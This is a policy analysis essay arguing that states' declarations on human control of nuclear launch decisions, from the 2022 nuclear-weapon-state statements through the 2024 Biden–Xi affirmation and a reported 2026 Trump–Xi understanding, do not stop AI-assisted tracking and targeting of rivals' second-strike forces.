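# Why declarations on human control of nuclear launch do not protect other states' deterrents

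## How a nuclear deterrent works and where launch decisions fit in

Since 2022, several nuclear-armed states have declared that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), will control any decision to use their nuclear weapons. These human-control declarations cover only who decides to launch a state's own weapons. A government can comply fully and still use AI to find, track, disable or destroy the forces that a rival relies on for retaliation.

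### Deterrence by retaliation

Deterring an opponent means persuading it that it would lose more than it would gain by acting. A nuclear-armed state does this by threatening nuclear retaliation. Its deterrent consists of the nuclear forces behind that threat and the sensors and command systems those forces depend on. Command systems are included because a missile does not deter an opponent who knows that its crew cannot receive an order.

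A nuclear deterrent works only if enough weapons would survive an attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return, which strategists call second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that as long as two nuclear powers both have this capability, striking first would be suicidal. The size of an arsenal therefore matters less than how much of it would survive. Twenty warheads on a submarine that nobody can find are a better deterrent than two hundred at a single airfield. States have mostly protected their weapons by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, or by hiding them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that accurate weapons and better remote sensing have made both methods less effective.

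A secure second strike also limits what a stronger state can demand in peacetime. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed alongside Lalwani, described contests between nuclear powers as depending more on resolve than on strength. If a rival presses a nuclear power hard enough over something it cares about, such as its territory or the survival of its government, that power can always raise the risk of nuclear war. A state that lost its second-strike capability would lose this protection even if no one ever attacked it.

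Analysts disagree about how secure a second strike has to be. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from a symposium of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, optimists hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough to put an attacker off. If they are right, a deterrent weakens gradually and rarely vanishes. That reduces the worry about AI but doesn't remove it, because a state whose forces have become easier to find will still feel less safe.

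Counterforce is the use of nuclear or non-nuclear means to attack an opponent's nuclear forces or the systems that direct them. Some writers define it more narrowly. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019), for example, uses the word only for physical attacks meant to disarm. The wider definition fits better here because a cyberattack that cuts a missile crew off from its commanders can matter as much as bombing the missile.

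An attacker who wants to disarm a rival completely must be certain of destroying every weapon because, as Loss pointed out in 2019, one surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage. Loss gave this requirement as the reason no country had by then attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal. A less demanding aim is to reduce the damage from a war that seems to be coming anyway. A leader who believes that enemy missiles are about to be launched may settle for destroying most of them. A "good enough" capability is sufficient for that, so improvements in tracking that fall well short of certainty can still change what a frightened government decides.

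Lalwani listed three ways to undermine a second strike: destroy the whole arsenal, disable the command networks so that no order gets through, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever is left. An attacker could combine them, using defences to intercept the few missiles that escaped the attack. Missile defence is not strictly counterforce, but it can leave the other state just as exposed.

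### Command systems and launch authority

The command networks, known as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), warn of attack, inform leaders, carry orders and direct nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States alone has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems must keep working during and after an attack. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, sums up the design problem as the "always/never" rule, which says the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order.

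Other states define NC3 differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China the term refers mainly to command-and-control software and applications, while the US definition covers a whole infrastructure, from situational awareness to the direction of forces. Two governments could therefore agree to limit AI "in NC3" and have different systems in mind.

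Launch authority is the power to order the use of a state's own nuclear weapons, and the procedure for doing so. In the United States, the president alone holds this power. According to the Congressional Research Service, if sensors detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior officers, who give their assessment and explain the options. The president chooses one, proves their identity with personal codes, and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Neither advisers nor Congress can overrule the order. Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines perhaps half that, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to consider the information and decide.

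*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), lists France, Russia and the United States as states where one leader decides whether to launch. Outsiders evidently do not know for sure whether China is another. The SIPRI paper suggests that China may require a collective decision, but *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, says that authority rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission.

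Launch authority determines who may order a nuclear strike, but not when or against what targets. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to a president doing so, apart from the laws of armed conflict. A president could study a map of another country's missile silos, made with extensive help from AI, and after deliberating order a nuclear strike on all of them. The decision would still be under human control.

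### The steps of a counterforce attack

Military planners break the work of hitting a target into stages. The US Department of Defense (2018), in its manual on joint targeting, uses find, fix, track, target and engage. The formula owes something to General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted in 1996 that it would become possible in the first quarter of this century to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recalls. For an attack on nuclear forces it helps to spell the sequence out a little more:

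1. Collect data. Satellites, drones, undersea sensors and intercepted signals supply information about the other side's forces. The military term for this, and for making sense of the results, is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, or ISR. Most of it goes on in peacetime, for years.
2. Detect. Something in the data stands out, such as a radar echo from a forest road or a faint noise at sea.
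3. Identify. An analyst or a program works out that the echo comes from a missile launcher and not from a tanker truck or a decoy.
4. Track. Sensors follow the launcher as it moves, so that its position is still right when a weapon arrives.
5. Plan. Staff match weapons to targets and work out routes and timing. The timing is hard, because any missile left alone for a few minutes may fly.
6. Decide. Somebody with the authority to do so orders the attack.
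7. Execute. The missiles fly, or the malicious code runs, and sensors check what has survived.

AI is useful at nearly every step on this list. Loss observed that sensors had multiplied faster than the analysts who read their output, and that earlier work on counterforce had ignored this problem by assuming that someone would recognise whatever a satellite captured. Software that reads images and signals quickly helps fill that gap in detection, identification and tracking. SIPRI also lists targeting, missile guidance and weapons delivery as uses for AI.

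A human-control declaration clearly covers one item on the list, the decision, and only when the weapon is nuclear. Many counterforce attacks can be carried out without nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues discuss anti-satellite weapons that could blind early warning, cyber operations against NC3, and conventional arms that AI makes better at hitting military targets. A state's declaration does not cover even the decision to attack by these means. Other rules may apply. A US directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which Su and colleagues note is a lower bar than the one the United States sets for nuclear use.

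Declarations on human control may cover more than the leader's decision to launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes that decision as the end of a long process involving many interdependent systems, and some official texts also cover actions critical to "informing and executing" it. On a generous reading, those words include some of the planning before a nuclear strike and some of the execution after the order, though Su and colleagues report that no state has fully spelled out which actions they cover. Even on this reading, the state has only promised to keep people involved at more stages of using its own nuclear weapons, and it remains free to carry out every one of those stages against a rival's silos.

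### Two dangers

AI brings two separate dangers to nuclear weapons, and arguments about the declarations often go wrong by running them together.

One danger is a mistaken launch, in which a state acts on false information from its own systems or those systems launch weapons without its decision. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to pass the alarm on. AI could make such errors more likely, since there have been few nuclear crises for it to learn from and people tend to accept a machine's output without much scrutiny (automation bias). Declarations on human control address this danger. They also have some value to every other country, because a missile launched by mistake could hit any of them.

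The other danger is that a rival's forces become easier to destroy. This can happen without any malfunction, and the danger grows as the other side's AI improves. Better testing and more reliable software make a mistaken launch less likely, but they do not protect a state whose mobile missiles can now be found.

Analysts differ on how far AI could weaken nuclear deterrents. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could let one power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation, something no state has been able to count on for decades. SIPRI is more cautious, expecting large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term and smaller ones to become more vulnerable.

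Diplomacy has mostly dealt with mistaken launch. Su and colleagues describe discussions between states about AI and nuclear forces as limited and centred on human control over nuclear use. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, leaders found it easy to promise that AI would not decide on a launch because they would never have considered letting it. This explanation fits a general pattern of governments most readily giving up what they did not want, but it is a guess about motives and may be unfair to officials who worried about automation in good faith.

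The dangers can also make each other worse. Su and colleagues describe several ways a state that fears for its forces can respond: build more weapons, move them about, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack and before the enemy's warheads land. The state may also automate more of its nuclear forces for fear of being too slow, and in a crisis it may be tempted to fire first, before its weapons can be destroyed. Each of the last three responses leaves less time to catch a false alarm or makes the state less inclined to wait for better information. So if nothing restrains the hunt for other states' weapons, the risk of mistaken launch can rise even among governments that keep their promises about human control.

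### Testing a promise

To tell which danger a text addresses, we can ask whose conduct it limits, which acts would violate it, and whether forbidding those acts would make the other state's forces safer.

A state that promises that a person will make any decision to use its nuclear weapons limits how it handles its own arsenal, because it can't hand that decision to a machine without breaking the promise. This would somewhat reduce another state's risk of suffering an accidental strike, which is a real benefit, but it would not make that state's submarines harder to find or its radars harder to blind.

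Su and colleagues suggest that states ensure drones and uncrewed submarines never carry nuclear weapons, and that nobody uses these craft to target nuclear infrastructure. The ban on carrying nuclear weapons would restrict a state's own arsenal but leave its rival's silos, submarines and radars as exposed to conventional attack as before. The ban on targeting would be a restraint pledge, which is a promise not to develop, deploy or use some capability against another state's deterrent. If states kept it, their rivals' forces would be safer, at least from drones.

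Whether a declaration makes the other side's weapons safer has to be asked separately, because a declaration can be about those weapons and still do little to protect them. For example, a state could promise that no AI will ever select a rival's missile launcher as a target. It could keep that promise while using software to detect, identify and track every launcher in the rival's country, as long as an officer then selected the targets by hand.

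## The 2022 statements by the nuclear-weapon states

Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons often confuse two documents from 2022. On 3 January the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises these five countries as "nuclear-weapon states". On 29 July France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper to a conference reviewing the treaty. Only the July paper contains a promise about human control, so neither document commits China or Russia to one.

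### The five-state statement of January

The *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States* (China Daily, 2022) is only a few paragraphs long. In it, the leaders call avoiding war between their countries one of their "foremost responsibilities" and affirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They also restate their treaty obligations and express hopes for dialogue and eventual disarmament.

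The statement does not mention AI, automation or human control. In the closest passage, each state says it intends to maintain and strengthen its national measures against "unauthorized or unintended use" of its nuclear weapons. A government could count a rule about AI as one of those measures, but it does not have to.

The leaders also reaffirmed their earlier statements on de-targeting, declaring that none of their nuclear weapons "are targeted at each other or at any other State". This pledge offers a worried rival much less reassurance than it appears to, because of what de-targeting involves.

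The statement also did little to ease international tensions. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use.

### The human-control clause, phrase by phrase

The July document, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), has the UN reference NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70. (The reference includes 2020 because the conference was due to meet that year, before the pandemic delayed it.) Paragraph 5 of the document lists nine measures for reducing nuclear risk. In the seventh, 5(vii), the three governments undertake to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

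The three governments described this commitment as "consistent with long-standing policy". So they were promising to carry on as before, and none of them had to give up a system or a plan.

In the phrase "human control and involvement," "control" suggests that a person can stop or change what is happening, while "involvement" could mean only that a person takes part somewhere. The "and" means a state must provide both. But the paper defines neither, and the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) reports that states still have no agreed definitions or guidelines. Each government can therefore decide how long an officer must look at a machine's output before approving it, or whether one officer may supervise a hundred automated judgments at once.

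The promise also covers only "critical" actions, and again each government decides which actions those are. A government could classify sorting a million satellite images down to a thousand as either critical or clerical work.

The words "informing and executing" extend the clause to what happens before and after the leader's decision. Informing covers whatever the leader needs to know before deciding, and executing covers passing on the order and carrying it out. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, lists detecting and characterising an attack, "adaptive nuclear planning", and conferences between the president and advisers among the essential functions of the US command system. All of these inform a decision. The working paper is therefore broader than the 2024 affirmation by the US and Chinese leaders, which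 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

"Sovereign decisions" are the ones each government makes for itself. The adjective suits three allies with separate arsenals, none of which wants to suggest that the others have a say in its choices. It also limits the clause to each state's own decisions. France's promise therefore covers French decisions to use nuclear weapons, but not the use of a French sensor to follow a Russian submarine.

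"Employment" is the military term for use. Here it means only the use of nuclear weapons, so the clause does not cover conventional or cyber attacks on a rival's deterrent.

### The American sentence and whether it still stands

The posture review, published in October 2022, contains nearly the same commitment as paragraph 5(vii). The United States commits to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The word "terminate" adds slightly to the commitment, because it means that a person must also be involved in ending nuclear use.

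According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon adopted a definition in 2012 under which a person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a human operator to select specific targets and authorise attacks on them. A person "on the loop" can step in to stop an automated action, but the machine does not need their input. This definition works for a drone but gives little guidance for "informing", which happens before any attack.

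Two former officials described the sentence's origins in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the middle of that year Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the government pledge not to use AI for such decisions. McGuire remembers Defense Department colleagues finding the idea odd and wondering why anyone would do such a thing. The sentence "slipped into the review" almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". This is one person's recollection, but it supports a suspicion raised about leaders in general in the AI Frontiers commentary, that the promise was easy to make because nobody had wanted to do what it ruled out.

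The other official, Pranay Vaddi, was senior director for arms control at the National Security Council. He recalls that the American sentence came first and that Britain and France adopted versions of it later in the year. The three states may have drafted their statements in that order, but they published them in a different one. Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, and both that strategy and the three-state paper came out before the public version of the review.

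The sentence remains US policy in 2026, despite the change of administration. The clearest evidence is the national report that the Trump administration issued in May 2026, ahead of that year's NPT review conference. In the passage that the Arms Control Association quotes, the government promises to keep a person in the loop in every case, for both "informing and executing" any presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. The passage omits the limiting words "all actions critical to", which makes the promise slightly broader on paper, though the change may only be tidier drafting. Vaddi also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2026 that the position had not changed and that nobody was considering handing the decision to AI.

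No newer posture review has replaced the 2022 document. In March 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators there would be no formal review and praised the "declaratory policy" of Trump's first term, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* reports that Colby and a colleague confirmed in August that declaratory policy would not change. These remarks are weaker evidence than the national report because declaratory policy usually means a government's statements about when it would use nuclear weapons, while the human-control sentence is about how it would decide.

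Congress set out a similar policy in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, under which AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on nuclear use. Vaddi reads this as going beyond the posture review, because it seems to require action by someone besides the president, such as a theatre commander with delegated authority. The passage is narrower than the review in another respect, because it covers executing a decision but leaves out "informing", the word on which any broader reading of these texts depends.

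### How far "informing" reaches

A defender of the clause can argue that it does restrain the search for other states' weapons. Suppose a president is considering a nuclear strike on a rival's mobile missiles. The strike is an option only because a person or program has located them. A map of their positions informs the decision, and making the map seems to be a "critical" action because the strike would be pointless without it. On this reading, the three governments have promised human control over target intelligence produced by AI, and that intelligence is a good part of what their rivals fear.

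The wording allows this, since paragraph 5(vii) does not limit "informing" to news of an incoming attack. The American review treats nuclear planning as a core function of the command system, and such planning requires targets.

The context counts against the broad reading. In the Department of Defense's review, the sentence closes a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches, the rest of which deals with alert levels, safeguards, sensors that detect incoming attacks, and giving the president time to think. McGuire says in ChinaTalk that the restriction concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. He calls the common paraphrase "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely useful throughout the command system, above all in warning and detection. The people who worked on the American sentence do not appear to have intended the broad reading, though their intentions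 don't settle what Britain and France meant, and a text can cover more than its drafters had in mind.

Even if the defender is right, the clause only requires a person to be involved in making target intelligence. It does not require anyone to stop making it. Suppose software searches a night's radar images and flags forty objects as probable missile launchers. An analyst looks at each one, rejects six as timber trucks and approves the rest. Planners assign weapons to the remaining thirty-four, and the president decides whether to attack. The state has complied in full because people controlled every critical action, but its rival can no longer count on those thirty-four launchers. If anything, the analyst's review has made the attack more dangerous, because it kept planners from assigning weapons to the trucks.

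A better objection is that human review takes time, and a mobile launcher may drive off while an analyst is studying the picture. If "control" required a qualified person to examine the underlying images and reach an independent judgment, the clause would slow the last stage of a hunt for launchers. A few might survive because of it, which would be a real benefit to the rival. But the working paper sets no such standard, and analysts have ample time in peacetime for the slow work of learning where a rival keeps its launchers and how they move.

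Whether the clause applies also depends on what kind of weapon the attacker means to use. Vaddi gave the example of a mobile launcher hidden in a forest. If the intelligence is slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. A conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy it faster, and planners would no longer need to reserve a nuclear weapon for that target. If they used the same map of launchers for a conventional strike, paragraph 5(vii) wouldn't apply even on the broadest reading, though the state that owned the launcher would lose it either way.

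Vaddi went further and imagined a president approving an option to destroy China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous systems already in the region would find and hit their targets without separate approval for each strike. If those systems carried nuclear weapons, critics could make a strong argument, based on the word "executing", that the United States had broken its promise. Vaddi noted that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now. If the autonomous systems carried conventional explosives, the working paper would not apply to them.

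### The promise not to target

Paragraph 5(iv) comes closer to a promise about other states' security. France, the United Kingdom and the United States declare there, "We do not target our nuclear weapons at any other State's territory", and commit to keeping to this. It is the only one of the nine measures that concerns targeting.

The practice goes back to January 1994, when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their countries' strategic missiles at each other by 30 May. Britain and Russia made a similar agreement in February, and China and Russia issued a joint statement the same year. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four US strategic missile types then in service carried no target information after the change. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that always needed some setting, so its crews set it to a patch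 of open ocean.

De-targeting protects against an accidental launch, because a missile aimed at the ocean should come down in the sea and not on Moscow. The human-control clause also addresses the danger of a mistaken launch. De-targeting offers almost no protection against a deliberate attack because, according to the same summary, crews can put the targets back in "seconds to minutes". Feiveson (2000), in *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, called the US–Russian pledge symbolic only and wrote that the missiles kept their wartime targets in computer memory. This doesn't quite match the claim that most American missiles held no target data, but in either case de-targeting would delay a planned attack by a few minutes at most.

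The American review is more explicit about this than the joint texts. It describes open-ocean targeting as a "day-to-day" practice of US strategic forces, a description that would not cover a day on which the president was considering a first strike.

The promise also does not restrict war planning. A government can have no targets loaded in its missiles and still keep a full list of them. The United States has long required its forces to be capable of "damage limitation", which the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) describes as calling for a massive strategic nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed adversary. Colby, who was leading a less formal nuclear strategy review in August 2026, reportedly wanted to give this requirement less emphasis without necessarily dropping it. A damage-limitation attack requires current knowledge of where the adversary's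 weapons are. So a state that had kept every de-targeting pledge since 1994 would still have a standing reason to search for its rivals' missiles, and paragraph 5(iv) does not stop it from using AI to do so.

The wording has other gaps. It covers only "our nuclear weapons", so it does not restrict where conventional missiles are aimed. The working paper refers to another state's "territory", which, read literally, excludes submarines on patrol in international waters. I doubt that this gap was deliberate, since nobody can aim a missile in advance at a submarine whose position they don't know. The January statement avoids it by using the phrase "at any other State".

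Critics of the 1994 de-targeting agreement said that nobody could verify it and that it had no practical military significance, while supporters valued it as a sign of better relations between Washington and Moscow. The Arms Control Association recorded both views in an article on Yeltsin's later offer to stop targeting NATO countries. The supporters' view was reasonable in 1994, but the non-targeting promise no longer meant much as a sign of good relations by the summer of 2022, when the working paper repeated it a few paragraphs after condemning Russia's war and its "reckless nuclear actions".

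The three governments' 2022 statements contained no pledge against searching for each other's deterrents, or for Russia's and China's. Vaddi, speaking in a personal capacity, thought that in calmer times countries might agree to leave missile submarines alone. But he saw a difficulty: the United States generally wants other countries to have a stable second strike, yet in a nuclear war it would want to be able to find their forces. If AI gave it an advantage in detecting submarines, he said, the United States "would not want to forswear that capability". At least for Washington, the lack of a pledge therefore looks more like a requirement of its nuclear strategy than an oversight.

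### Who stayed out, and what the texts bind anyone to

China and Russia did not join the July paper, though both joined other papers at the same conference. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2022 NPT Review Conference* lists papers from all five states on strategic risk reduction and on a glossary of nuclear terms. The July paper accused Russia of an unlawful war of aggression, so Russia could hardly have sponsored it. China's reasons are less clear. Vaddi says the United States worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from Beijing, which led to the 2024 affirmation.

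India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty's group of five, took no part in either document. India and Pakistan have since supported human control in their own statements.

The conference did not adopt the working paper's ideas either. The paper's sponsors had offered their list as measures the conference could endorse, but the conference ended without an agreed outcome. Wan reports in *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the conference president attributed this to Russia's delegation alone. The draft outcome document would have committed the five nuclear-weapon states to maintain their de-targeting practices and called on them to report on such steps at later meetings. These reports would not have verified anything, but other governments could have asked questions about them. The UN General Assembly later cited the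 human-control language in a resolution.

None of these texts is a treaty. The January statement is a declaration by leaders, the working paper is a submission to a conference, and the posture review is one administration's account of its own policy. The working paper's sponsors stated their policies ("we will maintain", "we do not target") but set up no inspections or complaints procedure. The United States treats such promises as political commitments, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes may not need any action by the Senate. They can therefore be issued and withdrawn quickly, and a future president could drop the human-in-the-loop sentence without anyone's approval. Section 1638 would outlast that decision, since only Congress can repeal it, but it is a statement of policy about how Americans carry out their own president's orders.

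## What US and Chinese leaders affirmed in 2024 and 2026

China took no part in the 2022 human-control clause. It made its first statement on human control of nuclear launch on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in Lima, and both governments published that statement. In 2026, after a meeting in Shenzhen, an American official announced that Xi and Donald Trump had agreed to a much broader principle, that people must be involved in every major military decision. The official's account is the only record of that agreement.

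### The Lima sentence

According to the White House's readout (its own summary) of their meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is almost identical in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), except that the two presidents "stressed" the need, a difference that doesn't seem to affect the meaning.

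Neither sentence mentions AI, so readers have to infer it from the rest of the paragraph, which is about AI in both readouts. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from China's state news agency Xinhua, is more explicit and describes "human control, instead of AI" over the decision.

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 three-state wording also covers actions "informing and executing" a decision. That narrower scope may be why China could accept it. In September 2024, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text promising human control and involvement "for all actions" concerning nuclear use. China did not sign that text, but it accepted the Lima sentence two months later.

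A reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether Beijing's position had moved. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan replied that there had been no such agreement at the leaders' previous summit, in Woodside, California, in 2023, and that there was one now. He left the press to "fill in the gaps". The narrower wording may explain why China agreed, but this is a guess, because the Seoul text covered much besides nuclear weapons and China may have objected to another part of it.

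NPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that the sentence was new for China. Earlier official talks had done little to prepare for it. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reports that the two governments briefly resumed nuclear arms talks in November 2023, but these stalled. Their first formal talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, apparently did not address nuclear decisions.

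Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and he did not claim that the sentence had averted anything. He was concerned that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree "on basically anything in those spaces". He described human control over nuclear use as a "straightforward proposition" to begin with.

He also classed the Lima sentence as nuclear risk reduction rather than arms control. He explained that arms control is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction is about avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. Using AI to find another country's missiles fits neither description well, since it changes nobody's arsenal and an attacker would do it deliberately.

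China had more reason than the United States to care about that gap. Dawn cites Pentagon estimates that China had about 500 operational warheads in 2023, against 1,770 deployed US warheads, and notes that China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that intends only to retaliate depends entirely on the weapons that survive the opening attack. Beijing learned from the Lima sentence that an American would decide whether to launch that attack.

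### What the readouts commit anyone to

Biden and Xi signed no joint text in Lima. Each government wrote its own account, so the safest statement of what they agreed is whatever appears in both. Both accounts clearly include the sentence on human control of nuclear launch.

Its wording is still weaker than a promise. Affirming "the need to maintain" human control states a principle, and "maintain" implies that both countries already follow it. Sullivan told reporters that the American readout would present this "as an agreement", although the sentence does not contain that word. The wording is probably normal for diplomats, but it leaves unclear what either government would have to do differently.

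Like the 2022 paper, the readouts define neither "human control" nor the point at which "the decision" begins. The two governments also set up no inspections, reporting or complaints procedure. It is hard to see how they could have verified compliance with the principle, since each would have had to show a rival how its command software works.

The affirmation also did not bind Biden's successor. When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry it out, Sullivan answered that he had "no assurances of any kind". The Trump administration repeated the American commitment to human control in 2026, but as a statement of American policy, which did not require an understanding with China.

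### "Prudent and responsible" military AI

According to the next sentence of the American readout, the leaders also stressed the need to consider potential risks carefully and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". This is the only sentence about AI in either readout broad enough to cover the surveillance, cyber operations and conventional targeting that could weaken a deterrent.

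It is also too general to forbid any of them, because it names no weapon, target or activity. A government can consider the risks carefully and then go ahead, and each government judges for itself what is prudent. An admiral could argue, for example, that prudence requires knowing where the other side's missile submarines are.

Suppose a navy trains software to pick out submarines from years of underwater recordings. Engineers test it against the navy's own boats, lawyers review it, and trained operators check every detection. This is about as responsible as weapons development gets, yet it makes the rival's submarines easier to find. To protect those submarines, a sentence like this would have to prohibit a specific act, such as trailing missile submarines in agreed waters.

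China's account omits the sentence, along with the American phrases about addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety. It keeps the phrases about international cooperation and "AI for good for all". Governments choose what to put in their readouts, so the omission does not prove that Xi rejected the idea. But anyone who wanted to hold China to "prudent and responsible" development would have to rely on an American summary of what Xi said.

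### What American law adds

The following month, Congress passed section 1638, its statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons. It covers a different moment from the statement Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, although Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes the two as the same policy. The statute's requirement for "positive human actions" applies when the military carries out a decision that the president has already made, so it covers an American officer who turns a key. The Lima sentence does not obviously cover that officer.

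The statute made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including human action, the functioning of the weapons, and the process for validating messages from commanders. Validation matters because if software wrongly accepted a forged launch order as coming from the president, people could carry out every later step correctly and still launch without authority.

Still, the provision has limited legal force. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives its title as "Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence to support strategic deterrence", and the policy uses the word "should". Congress usually uses such language to tell the executive what it expects without creating an offence or a penalty. The provision also leaves a great deal of room for AI. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop it, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear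 Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the military may use AI in early warning and strategic communications as long as people make the critical decisions.

Congress also listed some uses of AI that it favoured. One was reducing the risk of collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to people and property near a target. That benefit arises only when American weapons hit something, so Congress seems to have regarded some help with planning strikes as a good use of AI. It then called for "particular care" that AI should not endanger "our Nation's most critical strategic assets", meaning American ones. Section 1638 contains nothing against using American software to track China's mobile missiles.

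### The unwritten agreement from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

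China's written account is quite different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military operations. Xinhua reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it attributes the remark about AI only to Xi.

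Xi's phrase was not new either. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) used it in a headline about his visit to the White House in September, so it is unlikely to be Chinese shorthand for a military deal struck in Shenzhen.

More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement Bessent described would work. There were also reasons to expect that putting it in writing would be difficult. Before the May summit, Wang (2026) had warned in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the two sides might struggle to agree on military AI. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump spoke out against global rules for AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

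Bessent may well have summarized the conversation fairly, since neither leader would have had much reason to object to agreeing aloud that machines should not start wars. Whether China considers itself committed to a rule about military operations is much less certain. The evidence for the Lima affirmation is better on this point, because Beijing published the sentence itself.

### Testing the broader rule

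If both governments accept the rule as Bessent stated it, it would fill a gap in the declarations described so far. Those declarations cover only nuclear weapons, so they leave a state free to let software decide on a conventional attack against a rival's missile silos. Such an attack would surely count as a major military operation, so Bessent's rule would require a person to be involved in launching it.

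This rule would matter if an automated system might otherwise start the attack, but a government that wanted to destroy a rival's deterrent would hardly leave the decision to a machine. More plausibly, software would locate China's mobile launchers and match weapons to them. During a crisis over Taiwan, officers would take the plan to the US president, who would question them for an hour and then order the attack. China would lose most of its missiles even though the US had kept the rule by having a human make the decision.

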